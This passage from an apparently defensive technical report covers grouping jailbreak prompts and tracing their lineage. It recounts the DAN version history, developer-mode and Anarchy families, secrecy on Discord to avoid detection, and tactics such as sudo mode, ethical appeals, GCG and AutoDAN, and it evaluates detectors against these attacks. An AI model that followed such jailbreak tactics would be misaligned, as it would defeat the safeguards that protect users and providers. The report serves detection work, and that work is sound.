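Flagged prompts arrive continually, and regrouping the whole collection for each one would be wasteful. The simplest way to update the groups is union-find. The program looks up the new prompt's nearest neighbours and joins it to the group of any that pass the threshold. If those neighbours belong to different groups, the groups merge. Union-find can't easily undo a merger, so false links accumulate until someone rebuilds the groups.

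A program can instead compare each new prompt with one representative of each group. *PackHero* (2025) uses this method to identify packers, tools that disguise malware by compressing or encrypting it. Its representative is the medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the others. This requires few comparisons, but in a loose family a new prompt may closely resemble a member on the edge and still be far from the medoid, so the program may wrongly leave it out. Storing several representatives of each loose family would reduce these errors.

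HDBSCAN has a similar shortcut, which places new items in existing clusters without recomputing them and gives each item a membership strength. *Hodoscope* (2026), a tool for finding misbehaviour by AI agents, tested whether low strength picks out unusual actions. On two of its test sets, the best HDBSCAN setting ranked the target action 4th and 20th, compared with 1st and 4th for the tool's own method. The shortcut also can't create a cluster, so copies of a new jailbreak would remain noise or join the wrong family until the next full run.

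Working in batches avoids that problem. *Calibrated Similarity and Graph Clustering for Open-Set Animal Re-Identification* (2026), which identifies individual animals in photographs, computes two tables of similarity scores. The first compares the new photographs with one another and determines the groups. The second compares them with photographs of known animals and is used only to assign each group an identity. A provider could group a day's flagged prompts in the same way and then compare each group with the known families. A badly edited copy would then matter less, because the rest of its group could still match a known family.

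Occasional full regrouping is still necessary to correct errors that build up between runs. Even then, a program can skip any connected component that has received no new links if it clusters each component separately, as Lauren and colleagues do. After regrouping, the program also has to match the new groups to the old ones, for example by shared members, or a family may get a new number and appear to be new.

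## Tracking a template as it spreads and changes

Grouping shows which prompts are related, but not which came first or which was copied from which. Working that out requires dates and a rule for choosing each variant's parent. Dates are uncertain even for DAN, which has a fuller public record than most templates.

### The dated history of DAN

DAN appeared on Reddit in mid-December 2022. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) and Business Insider both credit it to a college student who posted as walkerspider. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits another user, Seabout, with the first instructional guide, on 15 December. These accounts can both be right if walkerspider wrote the first prompt and Seabout the first guide. An article reposted on Slashdot shows an exchange in which the chatbot tells walkerspider the date is 14 December 2022, but the article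 says the user had tricked it into giving a wrong date.

Within days, users found that the prompt no longer worked, so they reworded it until it did and posted the new versions as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. Gorrell, in *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*, dates version 5.0 to 4 February 2023 and describes it as another user's version of walkerspider's prompt. Version 5.0 added a game in which the chatbot lost points for dropping its role. Most jailbreak variants aren't labeled this way, but the people who edited DAN said what they were editing, so its version numbers are the closest thing to a published lineage for a jailbreak.

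Shen and colleagues' collection gives a different start date. Its first prompt from "Basic", the group that includes the original DAN, was posted on 8 January 2023 in a Reddit forum for sharing prompts. Its variants from other Reddit forums and the chat platform Discord date from 9 February onward. The Post describes users posting new versions on Reddit between those dates, so the month-long gap probably comes from how the researchers collected prompts. They took only posts with a jailbreak tag from r/ChatGPT, the largest ChatGPT forum, and the earliest prompt they got from it dates from February.

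| Group | First seen | Last seen | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 January 2023 | 11 October 2023 | 426 |
| Group with "betterdan" among its keywords | 8 January 2023 | 20 August 2023 | 454 |
| Advanced | 8 February 2023 | 15 November 2023 | 934 |
| Anarchy | 3 April 2023 | 9 September 2023 | 328 |

The "Advanced" prompts, which use a pretend developer mode, are more than twice as long as the Basic ones. They first appeared four days after DAN 5.0, and by 9 June a developer-mode prompt was the most popular entry on JailbreakChat. It is unclear whether this group descends from DAN, since the dates fit either a heavy rewrite or a separate idea. Shen and colleagues suggest that Basic died out because OpenAI kept patching ChatGPT. The Advanced group's last date is weaker evidence of dying out, because the collection ended only weeks later.

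The most typical prompt in a family may not be the one the others came from. In the Basic group, the prompt closest to all the others includes a points game like the one in DAN 5.0, so it is probably a later version and not the December original.

### From private servers to public websites

Templates usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. In September 2023, however, websites began to supply more than 75% of new jailbreaks each month. An analyst can't assume that a template on a website has an older copy on Reddit or Discord, since the Exception and Narrative families never appeared outside the website FlowGPT.

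The "Anarchy" group spread much more slowly. It reached websites 109 days after it first appeared on Discord, and Reddit after 142 days. Shen and colleagues found Discord comments asking people not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection, and think the delay may have been deliberate. Anyone watching only Reddit would have dated the group's start to late August, almost five months after it first appeared.

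Most templates didn't spread far. Groups of fewer than nine prompts lasted 42 days on average and involved two accounts, while larger groups lasted 208 days and involved 24. The researchers suggest that people copy and edit prompts that work, while the rest soon disappear.

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, but 28 were active for more than 100 days. The busiest account posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days. Successive versions of a template from one account are far easier to put in order than copies posted by strangers. A provider can use its own account records to order versions in the same way.

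### After 2023

Later records contain little evidence of how templates spread. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected attack prompts from Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and security forums between January and May 2025. Of the final set, 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from GitHub and 8% from the forums. These shares can't show whether Discord has regained its lead over websites, because the researchers did not monitor prompt-sharing sites such as FlowGPT.

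The paper also removed near-copies, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.85, which cut 312 prompts to 198. A study of lineage would need prompts like the 114 it dropped. The data are a snapshot. The paper's diagram of a jailbreak passing from a forum through GitHub, Discord and Twitter to Reddit is a hypothetical example.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) analysed public collections containing 2.2 million chatbot conversations. Only one collection, WildChat, had dates over a long enough period to show change. In it, the toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed roughly level, while the chatbots' replies became less toxic in June 2023. The researchers counted any conversation with a toxic user message as a jailbreak attempt, whatever the method, so they did not follow individual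 templates. Users could have replaced one template with another every few weeks without changing the overall toxicity or complexity of their messages.

### Popularity curves from JailbreakChat

The date of a post doesn't show how many people used the prompt. Piet and colleagues estimated usage from votes on JailbreakChat, where visitors could later change their votes. The Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, holds 188 snapshots of the site's data from 26 February to 27 December 2023. The researchers removed entries that needed several messages or lacked a placeholder for the request, which left 76 templates. They then turned the votes into a simulated sample of daily use in four steps.

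1. **Fill the gaps.** Some days had several snapshots and others none. They drew a straight line between the net votes (up minus down) in consecutive snapshots and averaged the values over each day.
2. **Find the peak day.** This is the day on which a template received the most net votes. They treated it as the template's first appearance and ignored all earlier votes.
3. **Pick a type of user.** Each simulated user has an equal chance of being a novice, who tends to choose templates with many votes, or an experienced user, who tends to choose templates whose votes are rising fast.
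4. **Draw a template.** They repeated steps 3 and 4 ten times for each day, which gave 3,000 prompts.

The probability of drawing template i is

P(i) = φ_i / (φ_1 + … + φ_m)

where m is the number of templates available that day. For a novice, φ_i is the net vote count. For an experienced user, it is the rate at which that count is changing. Negative values become zero.

Suppose an old template has 500 net votes and gains 2 a day, while a newer one has 100 and gains 20 a day. A novice picks the old template 83% of the time, and an experienced user picks the newer one 91% of the time. Overall, the newer template is picked 54% of the time, although it has only a sixth of the votes.

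The peak day presumably means the day with the largest gain. If it meant the day with the highest total, most counts would be flat or falling afterwards, and the experienced users would have almost nothing to choose from. Either way, the rule moves templates' dates later. A template posted in March that became popular in June counts as new in June, so a variant could seem older than its original. Shen and colleagues report that the site stopped updating after May 2023, so some templates that seem to arrive later that year may be older entries reaching their peak.

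The curves show one template overtaking another, but they use votes as a proxy for use and assume an even mix of users. They also cannot show a template changing, because every draw copies one of the 76 templates exactly and changes only the request. That leaves no edited copies for a lineage method to put in order. The researchers also added about 900 jailbreaks from the collection of Shen and colleagues. These are better for studying lineage because people actually posted them, with their edits, on known dates.

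### Linking each variant to an earlier one

The simplest way to reconstruct a lineage links each variant to its most similar predecessor.

1. Merge exact copies and give each distinct text the date of its first copy.
2. Sort the texts by date.
3. Compare each text with all the earlier ones and link it to the most similar, provided the score reaches a threshold.
4. If no earlier text reaches the threshold, start a new lineage.

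Here are four invented variants of one template, with their similarity scores.

| Variant | First seen | Similarity to V1 | Similarity to V2 | Similarity to V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 2 March | | | |
| V2 | 9 March | 0.90 | | |
| V3 | 20 March | 0.70 | 0.60 | |
| V4 | 6 April | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

At a threshold of 0.65, V2 and V3 both link to V1, and V4 links to V3. Suppose someone actually edited V1 into a fifth prompt and shared it only on a private server, where two users made V3 and V4 from it. The links for V2 and V3 are then roughly right, but V4 was not made from V3. The method misses the fifth prompt because it can choose parents only from prompts in the collection.

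### Building a tree by neighbour-joining

Biologists use neighbour-joining to build family trees of species, and the trees can include ancestors that nobody has collected. Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering (2026) applied the method to malware in *MalTree*.

1. Turn each similarity into a distance, for example 1 − similarity.
2. For every pair, calculate Q_ij = (r − 2) × D_ij − S_i − S_j. Here r is the number of items left, D_ij is the distance between i and j, and S_i is the sum of i's distances to all the others. Choose the pair with the lowest Q.
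3. Join the pair at a new point, which stands for their common ancestor. The branch from i to this point has length D_ij/2 + (S_i − S_j)/(2(r − 2)), and the branch from j has the rest of D_ij.
4. Replace the pair with the new point. Its distance to any other item k is (D_ik + D_jk − D_ij)/2.
5. Repeat until everything is connected.

Subtracting the sums in step 2 accounts for variants that have changed more than the rest. Such a variant is far from all the others, including its closest relative, so its raw distances are misleading.

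In the example, the sums for V1 to V4 are 0.75, 0.95, 0.95 and 1.05. V1 and V2 have a Q of 2 × 0.10 − 0.75 − 0.95 = −1.50. V3 and V4 also have a Q of −1.50, and every other pair has −1.10. Joining V1 and V2 gives V1 a branch of length 0.05 − 0.05 = 0 and V2 a branch of 0.10, so V1 is at the branching point. V3 and V4 meet at a second point, 0.20 from V1, on branches of 0.10 and 0.15. That second point is the missing fifth prompt. Real scores don't fit a tree this neatly, so an analyst would see a short branch where this example has one of length zero.

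The finished tree has no direction, so an analyst has to choose a root, usually the oldest variant, before the branches show which variants descended from which. Choosing V1 gives the correct history here.

### Matching groups between time windows

Sometimes an analyst needs only the history of whole groups. In *FP-Radar*, Nikkhah Bahrami, Iqbal and Shafiq (2021) traced such histories in a study of browser fingerprinting, which identifies a visitor's device by its settings instead of by cookies. They clustered the programming keywords in website scripts separately for each year of the 2010s, then linked clusters in consecutive years if their Jaccard similarity was above 20%. They recorded a merger when two old clusters matched one new cluster, and a split when one old cluster matched two new ones. An unmatched new cluster started a new line, and an unmatched old one could still be linked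 in a later year.

Suppose a March family has ten templates. In April, one group of eight contains five of them, and another group of six contains three. Their Jaccard similarities to the March family are 5/13 (38%) and 3/13 (23%). Both exceed a 20% threshold, so the family has split. At a 30% threshold, the second group would count as new, which is a false split. Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues saw the same trade-off. Higher thresholds gave fewer mergers and splits but more short-lived clusters.

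Tracking jailbreaks this way requires two changes. The researchers dropped clusters that lasted two years or less, and a similar filter would remove most jailbreak families. Programming keywords also stay the same from year to year, but users keep editing prompts, so two monthly groups from the same family may share no identical text. Near-duplicates should therefore count as shared members.

### Malware lineages

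Nobody seems to have published a reconstructed lineage for jailbreak templates. A preprint search returned Amalan and colleagues' malware tree and general work on evolutionary trees, though it could have missed a study that used different vocabulary. Malware is a useful comparison because malware writers also copy, edit and recombine one another's work, and samples also come with the dates they were first seen.

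Amalan and colleagues built trees from 103,883 samples in 538 families. They combined each sample's structure, its behaviour when run and an image made from its memory contents into one embedding. They tested the trees on pairs of samples joined at the same point. A pair counted as consistent if the sample with the shorter branch had also reached VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, first. With neighbour-joining and the oldest sample as root, 87.1% of pairs were consistent, compared with about 50% for a random order.

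The score depended heavily on the root. It was 81.1% with an arbitrary root and 63.1% with the root halfway along the longest path. The test also covers only the order of close relatives, so it doesn't show that the two samples share a parent or that the deeper branches are right.

The researchers checked some of those deeper branches on Mirai, a program that hijacks internet-connected devices and whose source code leaked. Their tree gave it five descendants that outside reports support. One of them, MooBot, contains 14 of Mirai's 37 distinctive function names, including all of the attack code, and adds new attacks. This suggests that someone copied the whole program and developed it further. Yet the Jaccard similarity between the two programs' lists of imported and exported functions was only 0.04, because their developers used different software libraries.

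The tree also shows Bashlite as a descendant of Mirai, but the two share only the functions for scanning and for shutting down other programs. According to the history that Amalan and colleagues cite, Mirai's developers took the scanning code from Bashlite, so the tree has the direction backwards for that code.

For jailbreaks, the best equivalent of a function name in code is a distinctive detail, such as an invented character or a copied spelling mistake. A list of the details a prompt shares with DAN may show whether it is a rewritten copy or a new template with one DAN paragraph in it, which a similarity score can't show.

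In *Malware Lineage in the Wild*, Ul Haq, Chica and colleagues (2017) allowed a version to have several parents. They first merged samples with the same set of functions, which reduced 1,354 samples of one family to six versions. Their method ignores collection dates, because samples may not turn up in the order they were written. They tested it on 631 releases of 13 ordinary open-source programs with known histories, and the order it inferred matched the real one 95% of the time on average.

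The method's most common error was to judge a version more similar to the one two versions later than to its immediate successor. In two programs, it also chose the second-oldest version as the root. It scored 64% on Notepad++, the only one of the 13 programs whose development branched and merged, and at least 91% on each of the others. A jailbreak that many strangers edit at once probably develops more like Notepad++ than like the other 12 programs.

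### When similarity is not descent

All these methods infer descent from similarity. This is usually safe for long passages of matching text, but two people can independently invent the same tactic, and embeddings may place their prompts close together. Neighbour-joining makes this worse because it attaches every item to the tree, related or not. Amalan and colleagues' tree linked Mirai to three families with no supporting evidence and no shared Mirai functions. Those links had much greater distances than the confirmed ones, so an analyst could discard them, but the researchers say the problem of finding a principled cutoff is still unsolved.

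Recombined templates cause a different error. If a user adds a developer-mode paragraph to a DAN prompt, linking the new prompt to the most similar earlier one records DAN as its only parent, and a tree can't show two parents. Ul Haq and colleagues handle this by finding the functions that a version did not inherit from its known ancestors and searching for them in other versions. The same search would work on sentences if it ignores stock phrases.

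A late sighting can split a lineage in two. Suppose V1 in the earlier example stays on a private server until May. V2 is then the oldest known variant. V3 scores only 0.60 against it, so V3 starts a new lineage, which V4 joins. When V1 appears, it links to V2, its closest match, and the two lineages stay separate. Neighbour-joining would still connect the variants correctly, because it uses dates only in the last step, when it places the root. But with V2 as the oldest known variant, it would put the root in the wrong place and show V1 as a descendant of V2, when V2 was copied from V1.

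The Anarchy group shows that a delay of this length is realistic, and the collection of Shen and colleagues missed more than the first three weeks of even DAN. A provider's own logs can fill some of these gaps, because people have to send even a secret template to a chatbot to use it. But users may have developed the template on another company's chatbot, and flagged traffic won't include early versions that triggered no filter. If the provider still has its unflagged conversations, it can search them for a newly discovered template and may find copies older than the first one it flagged.

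## Deciding whether a group is new

Once a provider has a list of known families, it has to decide whether each incoming prompt is a variant of one of them or something new. A program scores the prompt against every known family. If the highest score reaches a set threshold, the prompt joins that family. Otherwise the program reports it as new. The same rule works for a group of prompts, but someone has to choose how to score the group. If the group takes the best score of any member, one odd message can put the whole group in the wrong family, so it is safer to require that a good share of the members match.

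### False merges and false splits

Raising the threshold reduces false merges, where the program treats a new family as part of a known one, but increases false splits, where it reports a variant of a known family as new.

P4 is a complete rewrite of P1, and P5 is an unrelated role play. In the invented meaning scores used to compare Louvain with connected components, P4 scores 0.7 against the three Captain prompts and P5 scores 0.5. If a family is defined by descent, P4 should join the Captain prompts and P5 should not.

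| Threshold | P4 (score 0.7) | P5 (score 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Joins, correct | Joins, false merge |
| 0.65 | Joins, correct | New, correct |
| 0.75 | New, false split | New, correct |

At a threshold of 0.55, whether P5 joins the family depends on when it arrives. If it arrives before P4, its best score is 0.5 and the program reports it as new. If P4 has already joined the family, P5 scores 0.6 against P4 and joins too. When similarity is measured by shared trigrams, P4 scores zero, so it is a false split at any threshold.

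For a provider watching for new attacks, a false merge usually does more harm than a false split. A false merge puts new prompts in a family that analysts have already dealt with, so nobody reads them, and later copies are put there too. A false split only adds an item to an analyst's queue, and the analyst can spot the mistake by reading two texts side by side. If that takes ten minutes and an unnoticed new family does damage equivalent to 20 hours of work, it would be worth accepting up to 120 false splits to avoid one false merge.

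Frequent false splits may lead analysts to stop reading reports carefully. If 500 groups arrive in a week, five are new, and the program wrongly labels 10% of the others as new, analysts get about 50 false reports and at most five real ones. False splits also matter more when the provider wants to know how far a template has spread, because a family of 1,000 prompts looks much less serious when it is split into ten families of 100.

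### Scoring a grouping

To measure these errors, an analyst needs an answer key, a set of prompts whose true families are known. There are three common scores.

**Pairwise precision and recall** compare the program's groups with the key across every pair of prompts. Precision is the share of pairs the program grouped together that belong together in the key. Recall is the share of pairs that belong together in the key that the program grouped together. False merges lower precision, and false splits lower recall.

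**B-cubed** precision and recall are averages of per-prompt scores over all prompts. A prompt's precision is the share of its group that comes from its true family, counting the prompt itself. Its recall is the share of its true family that is in its group.

**The adjusted Rand index** (ARI) combines both kinds of error into one number and corrects for lucky guesses:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

Here S is the number of pairs that both the program and the key put together. If the program groups G pairs, the key groups K pairs and there are N pairs in all, then E = G × K / N is the value of S expected by chance, and M = (G + K) / 2 is an upper limit on S. A perfect match scores 1 and a random grouping scores about 0.

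The six sample prompts make 15 pairs. Under the descent sense, P1, P2, P3 and P4 form one family, and P5 and P6 each stand alone, so six pairs belong together. With trigrams and a threshold of 0.3, the program groups P1, P2 and P3, which makes three pairs, all correct, so precision is 3/3. It misses the three pairs involving P4, so recall is 3/6. For the ARI, E is 1.2 and M is 4.5, which gives 1.8/3.3, or about 0.55.

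| Method | Groups | Pairwise precision | Pairwise recall | B-cubed precision | B-cubed recall | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigrams, threshold 0.5 | P1 P2 / P3 / P4 / P5 / P6 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Trigrams, threshold 0.3 | P1 P2 P3 / P4 / P5 / P6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Meaning scores, Louvain | P1 P2 P3 / P4 P5 / P6 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Meaning scores, connected components | P1 P2 P3 P4 P5 / P6 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

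Two of these groupings have similar ARIs, 0.55 and 0.50, although one splits off P4 and the other absorbs P5. A provider that cares more about one of these errors should look at precision and recall separately. The scores also depend on how the key defines a family. If it defines families by tactic, connected components match the key exactly and score 1 on every measure.

Pairwise scores depend mostly on the largest families, because a family of 1,000 prompts has 499,500 pairs and a family of ten has 45. B-cubed gives each prompt equal weight, which helps small families a little. But neither score is much use for judging whether a program spots new attacks. If a program puts the first prompt of a new family into a known family of 1,000, pairwise and B-cubed precision both fall only from 1 to 0.998, even though the program has missed the only new attack in the data. It is more informative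 to measure what share of the new families the program reported as new and what share of those reports were right.

### No agreed list of families

All of these scores require prompts already labelled by family, and researchers don't agree on what the jailbreak families are. *Guarding the Guardrails* has seven. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) uses 15 patterns in four broad types. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbot defences by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses 67 techniques.

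A much larger count comes from *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, an audit of the research literature by Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026). They used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from security papers, then merged different names for the same attack, which left 2,521 distinct attacks. They sorted these into 507 categories of their own, 316 of them for jailbreaking. The jailbreaking categories cover 1,350 distinct attacks, about four each. Across the whole scheme, 106 of the 507 categories are placeholders for attacks that no paper in the collection mentions.

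The audit also shows why merging names is hard. One attack, GCG, which adds a machine-generated string to a request, appears under 29 names in 376 papers. Sixty of the categories each hold ten or more different techniques. Even with a shared scheme, two people who independently sorted 115 attacks didn't always choose the same category. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

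*SoK* compared 44 earlier schemes for classifying jailbreaks and prompt injections and found that no two grouped the methods of building an attack in the same way. Of the schemes' 1,488 categories, 709 described something other than how an attack is built, such as the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model. All of the schemes sort attacks by what they do or how they work, so even an agreed list of tactics would not show whether P4 descends from P1.

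### A scored test on prompt injections

Shen and colleagues did not check their 131 communities against family labels, and the studies that test detectors on unfamiliar attacks do not group prompts, so neither shows how often grouping wrongly merges or splits jailbreak families. The closest test that compares clusters with labels covers prompt injections. *SoK* clustered 4,663 templates without using any labels, then compared the clusters with technique labels that a language model had assigned. Those labels agreed well with the first author's labels for a sample of 300 records.

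The result depended heavily on the embedding model and its instructions. When the researchers instructed one model to represent how a prompt is built instead of what it asks for, k-means clusters reached an ARI of 0.39. The same model without the instruction reached 0.14, and another model reached 0.06. No method could have scored 1, because the test allowed 33 clusters and the templates had 631 combinations of labels.

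The best clusters were only moderately better than the cruder method of sorting the templates by the benchmark they came from. On adjusted mutual information, another score that corrects for chance, the clusters reached 0.51 and the benchmark sorting reached 0.40. Sorting by benchmark does fairly well because each benchmark tends to reuse a few techniques.

*SoK* also reports how often pairs of templates shared a cluster.

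| Pair of templates | Share in the same cluster |
|---|---|
| Same benchmark, same techniques | 98% |
| Same benchmark, different techniques | 39% |
| Different benchmarks, same techniques | 0.3% |
| Any random pair | 15% |

If a family is defined by tactic, the third row gives a false split rate of 99.7%. Templates that used identical techniques were almost never grouped together when different researchers had written them. Random pairs were grouped together far more often, but some of those pairs came from the same benchmark. The second row shows that templates from the same source were often wrongly merged. Flagged traffic comes from many writers, so a method like this would probably report familiar tactics as new whenever someone wrote them in a different style. If a family is defined by shared text, many of the same splits are correct.

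### Tests that hold out one type of attack

Tests of detectors offer some indirect evidence about unfamiliar jailbreaks. Researchers leave one type of jailbreak out of a detector's training data, then check how many prompts of that type it catches. Hawkins and colleagues did this for five types, using BERT, a small language model they trained to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts.

| Type left out of training | Jailbreaks missed |
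|---|---|
| Character role play | 4% |
| Superior model (the chatbot should act as a more capable one) | 0% |
| Sudo mode (the user claims to unlock unfiltered answers) | 0% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 4% |
| Ethical appeal (a moral argument for breaking the rules) | 8% |

The researchers attribute the near-perfect results in the middle of the table to similar types that stayed in the training data, since superior model, sudo mode and simulated jailbreaking all belong to one broader group. The overlap may be even greater, because they describe superior model and simulated jailbreaking identically in their list. Ethical appeal is the most distinct of the five types, and the detector missed it most often.

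The labels may also have made the test easier. Most of the data came from Shen and colleagues' collection, and the researchers' own classifiers, which were a little over 80% accurate, assigned most of the types. Two near-copies of one template could therefore receive different labels, so that one ended up in the training data and the other in the test. Holding out whole text families would prevent this, but it would require family labels, which are missing.

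These tests measure detection, so they can't show whether a grouping method would separate the held-out type from known ones. A detector only has to classify a prompt as a jailbreak. It succeeds on an unseen type when that type resembles known ones, and the same resemblance could lead a grouping method to merge the unseen type with a known one. A grouping test would add the held-out prompts to a collection of known families and count how many ended up in groups separate from those families.

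A provider could make some test prompts whose correct grouping is already known. Hawkins and colleagues enlarged their data by translating prompts into Spanish and back, then replacing some words with synonyms. Each copy made this way comes from a known prompt, so a program that reports it as a new group has made a false split. These copies can't reveal false merges. Testing for those would require prompts from people known to have worked independently.

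### How a fixed detector ages

A detector that nobody updates can give a rough warning of new families. If its miss rate rises, users have probably moved to jailbreaks unlike those it learned. Piet and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, as a detector on the first month of a collection of about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts. With its false alarm rate held at 0.1% of ordinary prompts, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months.

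They then retrained the detector every week in two ways. In the first, a person supplied the correct label for every prompt, which a real provider could not afford. In the second, called self-training, the previous week's detector labelled the new prompts, and they trained the next version as if those labels were correct.

| Detector | Misses at 1% false alarms | Misses at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
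| First month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly with human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own verdicts | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Self-training worked as well as human labelling because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's prompts were similar enough to the previous ones for the detector to label nearly all of them correctly.

Self-training did less well when the detector started with only one week of human labels. At a 0.3% false alarm rate, the self-trained detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for one retrained on human labels. With monthly retraining, it missed 4.4%, and at the longest interval tested it did no better than a detector that was never retrained. At a 1% false alarm rate, weekly self-training was slightly worse than not retraining at all.

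To save money, the researchers also tried retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about. The detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, again slightly worse than with no retraining.

Self-training is especially risky for new families. If the detector misses a family's first prompts, they enter the training data labeled as harmless, and the next version learns to let similar prompts through.

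The slow change may partly reflect how the researchers built the collection, because most of the jailbreaks are simulated copies of 76 templates. A detector retrained every week keeps receiving text it has already been trained on, and once it has learned a template, the remaining copies are easy to detect.

The miss rates count messages, so it is hard to tell from them how many templates got through. An average 28-day window holds about 360 jailbreaks, so a miss rate of 5.5% amounts to about 20 messages, which could all come from a single popular template. Real users also paste popular templates many times, so the message-based rate may be a fair guide to what a detector would miss in practice. The share of new templates missed would be more useful for estimating how often new families arrive.

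### Testing a template with other payloads

Piet and colleagues also built a four-step test, called active monitoring, based on what a template does rather than how it is worded. It is designed to find universal jailbreaks, including ones that resemble nothing on record.

1. Send the prompt to the chatbot and check the reply with moderation software. Continue only if the software finds the reply harmful.
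2. Use a language model to separate the template from the payload.
3. Put ten other harmful payloads into the template, one at a time, and send each result to a small model. Each payload asks for a different kind of harm.
4. Count the different kinds of harm in the ten replies. If there are at least five, the template is a jailbreak.

Counting the kinds of harm in the replies separates universal jailbreaks from two other cases. If the template has no effect, the model refuses the new payloads and the count stays near zero. If the prompt works only for its original request, the model may answer that request ten times instead of the new payloads, so the count is one.

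The researchers chose payloads that two small models, Mistral and Vicuna, refused when asked directly but answered inside well-known jailbreaks such as DAN. A harmful reply is therefore likely to come from the template. Some errors remained because Mistral sometimes answered harmful requests without any jailbreak, and the moderation software sometimes reacted to ordinary prompts with words like "wound" or "abuse".

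The test flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. It missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply and 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, many of which had failed. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives 4.1% as the share caught, but the abstract and results give it as the share missed.

On familiar jailbreaks, the self-trained detector was clearly better, though the test caught some that the detector missed. Of the jailbreaks the detector missed, 57% had produced a harmful reply, and the test caught three-quarters of those, or about 43% of all its misses. Because the detector missed so few, adding the test's verdicts only raised the share caught from 99.8% to 99.9%, while false alarms rose from 1% to 1.1%.

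Unfamiliar attacks gave a very different result. The researchers used two automatic methods that do not appear in their data, making 24 jailbreak templates with GCG and 32 with AutoDAN, and combined each template with 50 payloads.

| Attack | Successful prompts caught by the self-trained detector | Successful prompts caught by the payload test |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 14% | 79% |
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |

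The detector missed more than 85% of each kind, while the worst miss rate in Hawkins and colleagues' test was 8%. The difference suggests that "unseen" prompts vary widely in how far they are from the training data. One tactic left out of a collection of human-written prompts from 2023 is much closer to that data than a machine-generated string is.

The payload test can show which of the groups that match no known family are worth an analyst's time. Most groups of ordinary requests should fail it, so false splits do less harm and a provider can set a stricter threshold for joining a known family. The test can't replace the threshold in deciding which of P4 and P5 descends from P1, because both would pass if they were real jailbreaks.

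Grouping also reduces the number of queries the test needs. Testing each of the 3,000 simulated messages separately would take up to 30,000 queries, while testing one example of each of the 76 templates would take 760. However, the result applies only to the model used for the test. A template that fails on a small model might still work on the provider's chatbot, and some of the longest templates nearly filled Mistral's input limit and got little or no reply.

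### Counting distinct attacks without drawing boundaries

The number of families depends on the threshold, so two analysts with the same prompts can report different totals. An effective sample size avoids this by giving partial credit to prompts that partly resemble one another. Timm and colleagues used one when they tested combinations of jailbreak techniques. Their random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks against the chatbot Grok 4.5, but combinations drawn from the same pool of techniques overlap, so 63 may overstate the number of separate weaknesses. The formula is

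N_eff = (Σw)² / (wᵀRw)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each variant, and R is a table of similarities between variants, with 1 for each variant compared with itself. Each ordered pair of variants, including each variant paired with itself, contributes the product of its two weights and its similarity, and wᵀRw is the sum of these products.

For ten variants with a weight of 1 each and a similarity of 0.9 between any two, the top of the fraction is 10², or 100. The bottom is 10 for the variants compared with themselves plus 90 × 0.9 for the other pairs, or 91. The ten variants therefore count as 100/91, or about 1.1 attacks. If the similarity between any two were 0, the bottom would be 10 and they would count as ten attacks.

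Timm and colleagues weight each variant by the estimated chance that it would pass both a quick check and a longer one, so failed jailbreaks hardly count. They compare variants by the Jaccard similarity of their techniques, so they count attacks in the tactic sense. A provider interested in shared text could use trigram similarity instead. With equal weights, the six sample prompts, which form three families by descent, count as 3.75 attacks using their trigram scores but 1.64 using the invented meaning scores.

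The meaning scores give a low count mainly because even unrelated prompts have some similarity. If every pair in a collection scores at least 0.2, the formula never gives more than five, however many prompts there are. A thousand unrelated prompts would count as 4.98 if every pair scored exactly 0.2. Timm and colleagues reduce this problem by ignoring techniques that every variant shares. An analyst using embeddings could first subtract the typical similarity of unrelated prompts.

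The formula's count also rises little when a small new family appears. If one completely unrelated prompt joins the ten variants, the count rises only from 1.10 to 1.32, because ten of the eleven prompts still belong to one family. Giving each family a total weight of 1, shared among its members, raises the count to 2.09, but someone must first decide which prompts belong together.

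## Paraphrased and one-off attacks

When many people reword the same jailbreak template, grouping can split the family into small groups that each look new. A one-off jailbreak resembles no other prompt in the traffic, so methods that look for copies can't place it in a family. Among the sample prompts, P4 (the sailor in charge of a galley) is a reworded copy of P1, and P6 (the wedding breakfast) is a one-off.

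Suppose another user rewrites P1 and sends P7: "Act as the galley chief aboard a schooner, a man no question has ever stumped. Chief, how do I boil an egg?" With the requests removed, P7 shares no trigrams with P1 or P4. Compared by single words, it scores only 0.09 against P1 and 0.12 against P4. The three prompts therefore form three groups, although they came from one template. If 50 users each rewrote P1 differently and passed the result to four friends, an analyst would see 50 seemingly unrelated groups of five.

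Chaining does not help group such a family. When people edit one another's copies by hand, the intermediate copies link the first version to the last. A complete rewrite leaves no intermediate copies, and two users who both start from P1 never see each other's text.

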